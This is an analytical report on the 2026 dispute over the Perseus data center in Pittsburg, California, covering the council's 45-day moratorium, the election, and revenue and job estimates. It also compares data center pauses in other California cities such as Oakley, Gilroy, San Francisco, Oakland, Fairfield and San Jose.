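A ballot measure would have the same difficulty. Voters can force a referendum on an ordinance by collecting enough signatures before it takes effect, normally within 30 days. That deadline for the technology park's rezoning passed in December 2024, long before most residents had heard of Perseus. The approvals of the map and the building's design were administrative decisions, which aren't subject to a referendum. The moratorium couldn't be put to a referendum either, because the state election law reprinted in City of Hayward's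 *Chapter 3 Article 2 Referendum* exempts urgency ordinances.

Residents could still propose an initiative to ban new data centers in Pittsburg. It could change the rules for future projects and would last longer than a moratorium. But neither voters nor the council can override a vested right, so an initiative aimed at Perseus would probably end in court, with the city paying lawyers to defend it.

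The council's safest option is to remove data centers from the specific plan's permitted uses, or to require a council vote on each one. Either change would need the usual hearings and wouldn't affect Perseus. It would apply to Phases II and III only if AVAIO's map did not protect them or had expired.

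## The vote of 26 October 2026 and what followed

No council member asked for a moratorium at the June meeting. Nineteen weeks later, the council adopted one without a dissenting vote.

Opposition continued over the summer. At the council's meeting on 20 July, most speakers on Perseus opposed it, and many demanded a moratorium on the project or a reversal of its approval, according to GatherGov's *Pittsburg, California Development News* (2026), an automated digest of meeting recordings. The digest gets the developer's name wrong, so its other details may be unreliable, but the demands match those from June. Speakers also wanted the city to do more to reach Spanish-speaking residents. City Manager Darin Gale responded by describing how strict California's environmental review is.

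Health had become a bigger part of the case by then. Speakers in July brought up asthma, hearing loss, electromagnetic fields and premature death. Health was also the council's only plausible legal ground for including Perseus in a pause, but residents' fears alone would not have been enough.

### Why the council met when it did

*Pittsburg weighs moratorium on data centers* (Khalid, 2026) reported on 22 October that the council had directed staff to prepare a 45-day moratorium. The council most likely gave that direction at a regular meeting on Monday 19 October, since it usually meets on the first and third Mondays of the month. On that schedule, its next regular meeting would have been on 2 November, the day before the city election, but it held a special meeting on 26 October instead. California councils can pass urgency ordinances at special meetings, but not ordinary ones.

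The election probably had something to do with the timing of the vote. Two council members were running for re-election, and several of the project's best-known critics were also running. No publicly known application for a second data center required the council to act that week. However, waiting two weeks would have looked odd for a council about to declare an immediate threat. The political benefit was also limited, because California counties mail ballots about four weeks before an election and some residents had probably already voted.

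The vote was easy for the incumbents because they could show voters they had acted on data centers without provoking a lawsuit from AVAIO or a fight with the construction unions. Even Arlene Kobata, who had publicly defended Perseus in September, could support a pause that didn't affect it.

### What the council adopted

Residents used the meeting to press for a halt to Perseus, and Hughes called it contentious. The council did not give them that.

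News reports described the pause differently. Quintana wrote that it applied to "new data centers," which suggests a citywide rule. Hughes described it both as a moratorium on "any new data center construction" and as one on future construction phases. A ban on all new construction would have stopped Perseus, because AVAIO had not yet built it. The pause most likely barred the city from approving more data centers anywhere in Pittsburg and mattered most for Phases II and III of the technology park.

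It is unclear which facts the council cited as the "current and immediate threat" that state law requires.

### Was a pause without Perseus worth anything?

The October vote did almost nothing to help residents who wanted the city to stop Perseus, because AVAIO could still apply for its remaining permits and city staff could still issue them.

The pause probably didn't stop any other data center during those 45 days either. Perseus took 22 months to go from its state application in February 2024 to the city's approval of its design, so a similar building proposed on the day of the vote could not have won approval by 10 December, even without the moratorium. A smaller data center might have moved faster, because backup generators below the state's threshold don't need the Energy Commission's review, but there is no sign that anyone had proposed one.

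The pause is easiest to defend as a first step. State law allows extensions of up to about two years in total, which is enough time to rewrite the specific plan. Nearby Oakley treated its own 45-day pause this way. When its council adopted the ordinance in April, officials already expected to seek an extension in May and were discussing workshops on permanent rules, according to Contra Costa News' *Oakley Agrees to Urgency Ordinance for Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). If Pittsburg did the same, the October vote could affect what AVAIO builds on the other 54 acres, although AVAIO might argue that its subdivision map protects those phases too. Opponents would be right to call the pause an empty gesture if the council let it lapse without changing any rules.

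### The council election

Three of the five council seats were on the ballot on 3 November. The next day, Brown (2026) reported in *Incumbents Adams, Kobata and newcomer Shephard lead for 3 Pittsburg council seats* that Mayor Dionne Adams, Kobata and newcomer Sonja Shephard led in the early count. California counties keep counting mailed ballots for weeks, so the order could have changed. No final result has been found.

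The story's tags name eleven people, evidently the candidates. Four of the names are familiar from the dispute:

- Amhari Perkins, who started the petition against Perseus
- Pauline Johnson, a member of the Stop Pittsburg Data Center coalition
- Mark Linde, who organized residents on Nextdoor and asked for a two-year moratorium
- Wolf Croskey, evidently the chamber of commerce president who had warned the council of a backlash in 2024

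None of the four was in the top three. Opponents had promised in June to change the council's membership, but on the early figures they had not elected any of their own leaders. Kobata's lead is the most significant result because she had defended the project more openly than anyone else on the council.

Pittsburg elects its council members at large, so each voter could choose up to three candidates. Someone who cared only about stopping Perseus could have voted for Perkins, Johnson and Linde, which makes vote splitting a weaker explanation for the result than it first appears. The three may still have had large combined support, since candidates can win a race like this with votes from well under half of voters.

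The result is not a reliable measure of opinion on Perseus, because residents also vote on policing, housing and name recognition, and the incumbents had just voted for a moratorium. Shephard's position on the data center is also unclear. Her lead does not necessarily mean that an incumbent was losing, because none of the other three sitting members appears among the eleven names and one of their seats was presumably open. However, the early results suggest that anger over Perseus was not enough by itself to remove the council members most closely associated with it.

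### The dispute in November

The coalition kept campaigning after the election. Focal News' *Contra Costa Cities Race to Ban Data Centers as Environmental Justice Fears Mount* (2026), an unsigned article dated 30 November, quotes coalition member Marifer Miranda as saying that although the group was focused on Perseus, "it's really about all of the ones that are in the city." A campaign with that broader aim has more to gain from a moratorium than one opposing only Perseus, which was already approved. Miranda also cited the area's history of living between refineries, which Perkins's June petition did not mention.

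City officials had not given up on the project's benefits. Focal News reported new estimates from Gale and the city, which differ in places from the ones residents had seen earlier:

| | Earlier estimate | Estimate reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax per year | $1.83 million to the city, if the project is worth $1 billion | About $1.36 million |
| Sales tax per year | None given | About $1 million |
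| Construction jobs | About 100 on average, 150 at the peak | More than 1,000 |
| Permanent jobs on site | 20 to 30 | About 30 |
| Indirect jobs | None given | 190 |

The property tax figure is more cautious than the one in June. If it is the city's 18.3% share of the basic tax, the project would be worth about $743 million, close to the $800 million reported in the trade press. It can't be the total tax paid to all agencies, because the project would then be worth only $136 million.

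A data center sells little that California taxes, so the sales tax revenue would presumably come from tenants buying servers. To reach the sales tax figure at the basic 1% local rate, the city would need about $100 million of taxable purchases credited to it every year. That is possible for a building full of expensive processors, but the purchases would probably be concentrated in the years when tenants replaced their equipment. Together, the two taxes would equal just under 4% of the city's $62.8 million general fund budget.

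The construction figure is the hardest to reconcile with AVAIO's application. The city may have counted everyone who would work on the site at some point, while AVAIO counted how many would be there at one time. Both figures could be correct, but "more than 1,000 jobs" is misleading if many of them last only a few weeks. The 190 indirect jobs are presumably an estimate of employment at suppliers and local businesses, and are much less certain than the 30 on site.

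### Work at the site

By the end of November, Perseus had most of its main approvals but still lacked a number of permits, according to Focal News. This roughly matched Gale's description of its status in August. The state had cleared the way for grading and filling wetlands, so some site preparation may have taken place, but there is no sign that AVAIO had started constructing the building.

In August the data center was expected to be running in 2027, which now looks very unlikely. AVAIO planned on about 18 months of construction, so even a start in December 2026 would mean finishing around June 2028. The moratorium did not cause this delay, because it did not apply to Perseus. The missing permits are a more likely cause, though AVAIO may also have had other reasons, such as financing or finding a tenant.

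### The 10 December deadline

The pause was due to end on 10 December 2026 unless the council extended it. As of 5 December, no record had surfaced of an extension or of the written progress report due by 30 November. Focal News mentioned Richmond's extension in its account of the county's moratoriums, but only the October vote for Pittsburg, so an extension in early or mid-November is unlikely.

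On the council's usual schedule, its last regular meeting before the deadline was Monday 7 December. To hold a hearing that day, the city would have had to publish notice by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. It also had to post the agenda 72 hours before the meeting, so the agenda would show whether members planned to vote on an extension. The council could still have held a special meeting later that week if it had given notice in time.

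An extension needs four votes. If the early election results held, Adams, Kobata and the two members whose seats were not on the ballot would remain from the October council when the new term began. Those four could extend the pause without Shephard, but only if they all agreed.

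## Pauses in other Bay Area cities, April to December 2026

At least four Bay Area cities had paused data center approvals before Pittsburg did, and at least two more followed within a month. Most relied on the same state law, which allows an initial 45-day ordinance and two extensions. Gilroy already had a data center under construction and San Francisco had projects waiting for permits, while nobody had applied to build one in Oakley or Fairfield.

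This list is probably incomplete. Focal News reported that by the end of November, Richmond, in western Contra Costa County, had also adopted and extended a moratorium. The date of its first vote is unclear.

### Oakley

Oakley acted first, on 14 April. GovTech's *Oakley Becomes First Bay Area City to Halt New Data Center Proposals* reported that the council barred the city from accepting or processing data center applications. The dispute concerned the Bridgehead Industrial Project, a plan for ten buildings on 164 acres. The largest would cover 936,680 square feet, more than two and a half times the size of Perseus. The developer, JB2 Partners, wanted the option of putting data centers there, but dropped it after residents objected to the power and water the data centers would use. In March the council approved the project 4-1 and prohibited data centers on the site.

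By April nobody was proposing a data center in Oakley, but Councilmember Anissa Williams had asked for a moratorium. The municipal code did not define or regulate data centers. City Attorney Derek Cole told the council that it would face a harder decision if a developer proposed one before the city had rules, Contra Costa News reported. All five council members voted for the moratorium.

Oakley's staff supported the required finding of an immediate threat with a general list of problems in other communities, including noise, air pollution, crime and lower property values. None of it concerned a particular project in Oakley. A court might have found this evidence insufficient, but developers had little reason to sue because no application was pending.

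Councilmember George Fuller voted yes but doubted that the city needed a pause. Fuller argued that the council already knew data centers were coming, so it could just write an ordinance. The point was reasonable, since a moratorium gives staff time to write rules but doesn't require them to. Other members seemed to have chosen an outcome before the study began. Shannon Shaw, for example, said, "I do not want data centers to come in."

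Oakley's council adopted a second urgency ordinance on 12 May, according to NoticeRegistry. *California Moratoria*, a dataset of local pauses, lists the city's pause as extended. If the council used the full time state law allows, the pause will last until 13 April 2027. Officials wanted permanent rules by the end of 2026, but there is no sign that they have finished them.

### Gilroy

Gilroy, about 90 miles south of Pittsburg, is the closest parallel. In June, ABC7 News covered the two cities together because residents of both were protesting large data centers that officials had already approved. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, was building the Gilroy data center at 8050 Camino Arroyo.

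Gilroy's city council unanimously adopted a citywide moratorium on 14 September. Albanese (2026) wrote in *Gilroy council approves temporary ban on new data centers* that the city wanted to fix a process that had let Amazon's project through without public input. Staff would use the time to write zoning and operating standards specific to data centers, according to the Gilroy Dispatch's *Gilroy City Council adopts moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

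Mayor Greg Bozzo (2026) wrote in a newspaper column, *Why Gilroy is pausing new data center applications*, that the pause covered the "acceptance, processing and approval" of new applications. Gilroy therefore took the same legal risk as Oakley by halting processing as well as approval.

Gilroy's pause did not stop Amazon, whose site Gilroy Dispatch's *City Council extends Gilroy’s moratorium on data centers* (2026) still described as under construction when the council voted unanimously on 19 October to extend the pause. Amazon presumably had its building permits and had done substantial work, so it would have had a vested right under the ordinary California rule. AVAIO had not reached that stage in Pittsburg and depended on its subdivision map.

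Two cities just outside the Bay Area also adopted pauses. Marina, on Monterey Bay, stopped issuing data center permits in September while it reviewed its zoning, according to *Marina temporarily bans potential data center projects* (Chalhoub, 2026). In *People Are Fed Up with Data Centers*, the conservation group Save Mount Diablo praised a temporary moratorium in Patterson, in the Central Valley.

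### San Francisco and Oakland

San Francisco and Oakland passed 45-day moratoriums on new data centers on 6 October. Oakley and Gilroy had acted earlier, although Maxwell (2026), in *San Francisco and Oakland Pass 45-Day Moratoriums on New Data Centers*, called San Francisco and Oakland the first Bay Area cities to do so. San Francisco, whose city and county governments are combined, was the first county to pass one, Hughes (2026) reported in *San Francisco passes temporary moratorium on data centers as permanent rules eyed*.

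San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to ban new data centers and expansions of existing ones for 45 days. The ban on expansions applied to a current project by the data center company Novva, which planned to raise the capacity of its site at 400 Paul Avenue, in the Bayview neighborhood, from 9 megawatts to 36 by 2028. Another developer had reportedly filed for permits for a 160,000-square-foot data center at 1215 Michigan Street but had not started building. Activists were fighting two more proposals elsewhere in the city.

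Supervisor Shamann Walton, who wrote the measure, represents the district where most of San Francisco's data centers are. Walton objected to their environmental effects and to how little say residents had in some projects. The district has long had more than its share of the city's industrial pollution. The city also needed time to define what counts as a data center.

On 17 November the supervisors extended the pause by 10 months and 15 days, to early October 2027, because the city needed more time to study the environmental effects. Newman (2026) reported in *S.F. supervisors vote to extend pause on data centers for 10 months* that the extension would probably delay the Paul Avenue expansion.

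Oakland's city council approved a moratorium 7-0, according to *Oakland becomes latest in Bay Area to enact moratorium* (Russell, 2026). Two projects there had drawn attention. Behring Companies planned to turn the ground floor of a downtown building into a data center, with AI research on the floors above. The other project involved a company called Prometheus. Lateefah Simon, who represents Oakland in Congress, said she was in contact with Prometheus and "tracking" Behring's project, GovTech reported.

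Councilmember Carroll Fife, who sponsored the measure, had criticized developers for using non-disclosure agreements, which can keep information about a project from officials and residents. Yassin (2026) reports in *Fife's Moratorium Legislation Forwarded to Full Council* that a packed room supported the pause at a committee hearing in September and only three speakers opposed it.

On 10 November, the council voted unanimously to extend the freeze by ten and a half months. The freeze covers permits to create or expand data centers, so it should apply to Behring's conversion unless the company already had the permits it needed. An outright ban is among the options under study.

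Oakland's progress report shows how little a city can do in 45 days. *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/15/2026* (Yassin, 2026) reports that the planning department offered few recommendations and little data, and mainly asked for more time to hire consultants. Pittsburg, a much smaller city, also had 45 days.

A local group, Care for Community, gave Oakland's council a poll of 424 residents. About three quarters supported an outright ban and 2% opposed one. The planning director praised the poll for reaching people who might not attend a meeting. But the group was organizing speakers to support the moratorium, and it found respondents by knocking on doors and stopping people at transit stations. The poll is decent evidence that opposition went beyond the usual activists, but the percentages probably don't describe the city as a whole.

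The day after Pittsburg's vote, San Diego's council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium prompted by a developer's idea for a site near Old Town, according to KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026).

### Fairfield

Fairfield, in Solano County, adopted a 45-day moratorium on 10 November, also unanimously. Residents had organized against preliminary plans for a 150-megawatt data center, more than one and a half times the size of Perseus. In this case the idea came from the city.

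City Manager David Gassaway told the council that staff had approached NorthPoint Development in 2025. NorthPoint was planning warehouses on a 300-acre industrial park, and Gassaway thought a data center would be worth more to a city with a structural deficit. Another reason was that the equipment built for a data center could also serve as a backup power supply for Travis Air Force Base, which studies funded by the Defense Department had found needed more power infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *Fairfield enacts temporary moratorium on data centers*).

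NorthPoint had not applied to build a data center. It had asked the city to confirm that one would fit under a permit the planning commission approved for the park in August 2023. Fairfield's zoning code didn't mention data centers, and Gassaway said staff "sort of fit a square peg into a round hole." Staff supported the moratorium because it would give them time to amend the code.

This resembles the position of Phases II and III in Pittsburg, but Fairfield may have more freedom to refuse. A general permit for an industrial park does not usually give a developer a vested right to a particular building, and there is no sign that NorthPoint had a vesting map like AVAIO's.

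Fairfield's pause covers any project that devotes at least 5,000 square feet to servers and their supporting equipment, or that has an electrical load of at least 1 megawatt. It also covers the project's batteries and backup generators. A company can still have a server room that supports some other main business.

Gassaway proposed permanent rules at the same meeting. Data centers would have to be at least 3,000 feet from residential areas, use closed-loop cooling and stay below a fixed noise limit. They would be allowed only in the part of the city where NorthPoint had its site, and could occupy no more than 100 acres there. Perseus would meet the cooling rule but not the distance rule, since the nearest residential property line is a little over 400 feet from the building.

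Fairfield's pause will end on 25 December unless the council extends it.

### San Jose

San Jose had the most to lose from a pause. Joel Russell reports in *East Bay city hits pause on data center development* that PG&E had received applications for 7.2 gigawatts of new demand, mostly around San Jose. That is about 78 times the maximum demand of Perseus. The city had been trying to attract these projects and had an agreement with PG&E to make them easier to build.

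On 15 October hundreds of people came to a meeting at San Jose City Hall, many of them to demand a moratorium. Mayor Matt Mahan defended data center growth (Gaines, 2026, *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns*). The city was already writing standards for developers, including requirements for carbon-neutral electricity, sewer monitoring and regular reports on water and power use.

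Four weeks later Mahan and four council members proposed a pause. Residents feared that developers would get projects approved before the standards took effect, and Mahan said, "We want to make sure everyone is held to the same high standards." In *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect*, KQED expected the pause to last only a few weeks and described the proposal as effectively a pledge not to consider projects until the council adopted the standards, so San Jose may not have used an urgency ordinance. Menconi (2026) reported in *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium* that the council approved the pause on 17 November.

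Mahan changed his position less than it appears. The council could protect its standards without giving up on data centers, and the short pause gave developers a reason to want the standards finished quickly.

San Jose's planning commission unanimously recommended the standards the next day, with a change that would give commissioners more authority over new projects, according to Chu's *San Jose Planning Commission recommends data center standards* (2026). Pittsburg residents had asked for something similar in June. San Jose's council was due to vote on 8 December after months of lobbying, according to KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules*.

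### Monterey Park

The developer HMC StratCap wanted to build a data center of nearly 250,000 square feet in a business park in Monterey Park, a city just east of Los Angeles. The city had not approved the project when the council adopted a 45-day moratorium on 21 January 2026 while it considered a permanent ban. Hundreds of residents packed City Hall that day, according to LAist's *Monterey Park council approves moratorium on controversial data center*.

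The complaints were similar to those in Pittsburg. Residents worried about noise, air pollution and energy use, and said the city had not publicized the project. They also asked why the developer had picked a city where most people are Asian or Latino.

But HMC StratCap had only a proposal. Under rules that Monterey Park adopted in 2024, a data center in the business park needed a development agreement, which the council had to approve by ordinance, so the council still had the final decision. Also in 2024, Pittsburg's council gave up most of its discretion over data centers at the technology park.

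Monterey Park extended its pause to 21 January 2027, but on 20 April 2026 the council unanimously banned data centers throughout the city and declared them a public nuisance, according to *California Moratoria*. It also put a companion measure on the 2 June ballot. The pause had kept the project from advancing for the three months before the ban.

### The case for and against pausing

The best argument for a moratorium is that writing zoning rules takes months, and a developer can use that time to get a project approved under the old rules. This was a realistic worry in Fairfield, where NorthPoint had already asked whether its existing permit was enough, and in San Jose, where many developers were waiting for power. It was more speculative in Oakley. Pittsburg is unusual because it already had rules for data centers on the golf course. The council had adopted them less than two years earlier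 and needed time to reconsider them.

Supporters also value the time a pause gives the public. Oakland's mayor, Barbara Lee, called it "a moment to have the public weigh in." Save Mount Diablo argued that residents deserve time to learn about projects and organize for or against them. Pittsburg's moratorium came too late to give residents that time for Perseus.

San Jose council member David Cohen told San José Spotlight that an immediate moratorium could cause major disruption for uncertain benefits. He said the city was already asking developers to do what the standards would require. San José Spotlight's *Advocates worry San Jose will fast track data centers* reported another objection, that pausing work with interested developers made little sense for economic development. Yet Cohen and three other council members joined Mahan in proposing the November pause. A wait of a few weeks would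 do little harm to developers if they were already meeting the standards.

San Jose officials added that data centers already go through environmental review, public outreach and hearings like any other development. That is a fair answer where the process works as described, but Gilroy's experience with Amazon suggests that it doesn't always work that way.

Lost revenue is a more serious objection to a long moratorium. Fairfield's presentation put the overall economic value of a data center at $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, or $1.5 billion to $3 billion for a 150-megawatt project, though a city would collect far less. Perseus would cost about $8.7 million per megawatt, a little below that range, and Pittsburg expects roughly $2.4 million a year from it in property and sales taxes. That is still a significant amount for a city with a deficit. Fairfield also expected revenue from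 its tax on utility bills.

A pause also delays construction jobs, which is why building unions supported Perseus. Few permanent jobs are at stake. The potential loss of power infrastructure is harder to assess. If a developer would have paid for equipment that Travis needs, a ban could leave taxpayers to pay for it. But Gassaway did not need a decision within 45 days, and the city could keep negotiating with NorthPoint during the pause.

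California has about 5% of the country's data center capacity, and its share could fall to 1% as other states approve projects faster, according to Joel Russell's article. But a property broker quoted in the article blamed high electricity prices and long waits for grid connections, which city councils don't control. The Bay Area's moratoriums had barely begun when the article came out in April, so they can't explain a decline the industry already expected.

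Drew Glover, a venture capitalist who grew up in Oakland, told reporters that the discussion needed to go beyond a flat refusal. Most of the region's councils would probably agree, at least officially. San Jose and Fairfield were drafting conditions for accepting data centers, and Oakland was studying both regulation and a ban.

### How unusual was Pittsburg?

| City | First vote in 2026 | Length | Project at issue | Did the pause stop it? |
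|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakley | 14 April, 5-0 | 45 days, then extended | Bridgehead, already approved without data centers | No live project |
| Gilroy | 14 September, unanimous | Presumably 45 days, then extended | Amazon data center, under construction | No |
| San Francisco | 6 October, unanimous | 45 days, plus 10 months and 15 days | Novva expansion and other proposals | Yes, for now |
| Oakland | 6 October, 7-0 | 45 days, plus ten and a half months | Behring and Prometheus projects | Probably, if they still needed permits |
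| Pittsburg | 26 October, unanimous | 45 days | Perseus, approved but unbuilt | No |
| Fairfield | 10 November, unanimous | 45 days | 150-megawatt idea, no application | Delayed a possible application |
| San Jose | 17 November | Until the city adopts standards | Various proposals | Delayed approvals by a few weeks |
| Monterey Park (for contrast) | 21 January | 45 days, then extended to a year | HMC StratCap proposal, not approved | Yes, and a ban followed |

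Of the Bay Area pauses in the table, San Francisco's most clearly stopped an identifiable project. Oakland's may have stopped one too. The rest mainly affected proposals that developers had not yet made or could easily postpone.

Gilroy, like Pittsburg, approved a data center before adopting a moratorium. Amazon's building in Gilroy was already under construction, while Pittsburg's Perseus project still lacked permits. The obstacle to stopping Perseus was a legal right attached to a subdivision map. Because that right was much less visible than a construction site, residents could look at the empty golf course and reasonably think the council still had time to stop the project.

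Pittsburg was also slower to extend its pause than Oakley, which did so after 28 days, or Gilroy and Oakland, which did so after 35. San Francisco waited 42 days. By 5 December, Pittsburg's pause had lasted 40 days, and no vote to extend it had been reported.
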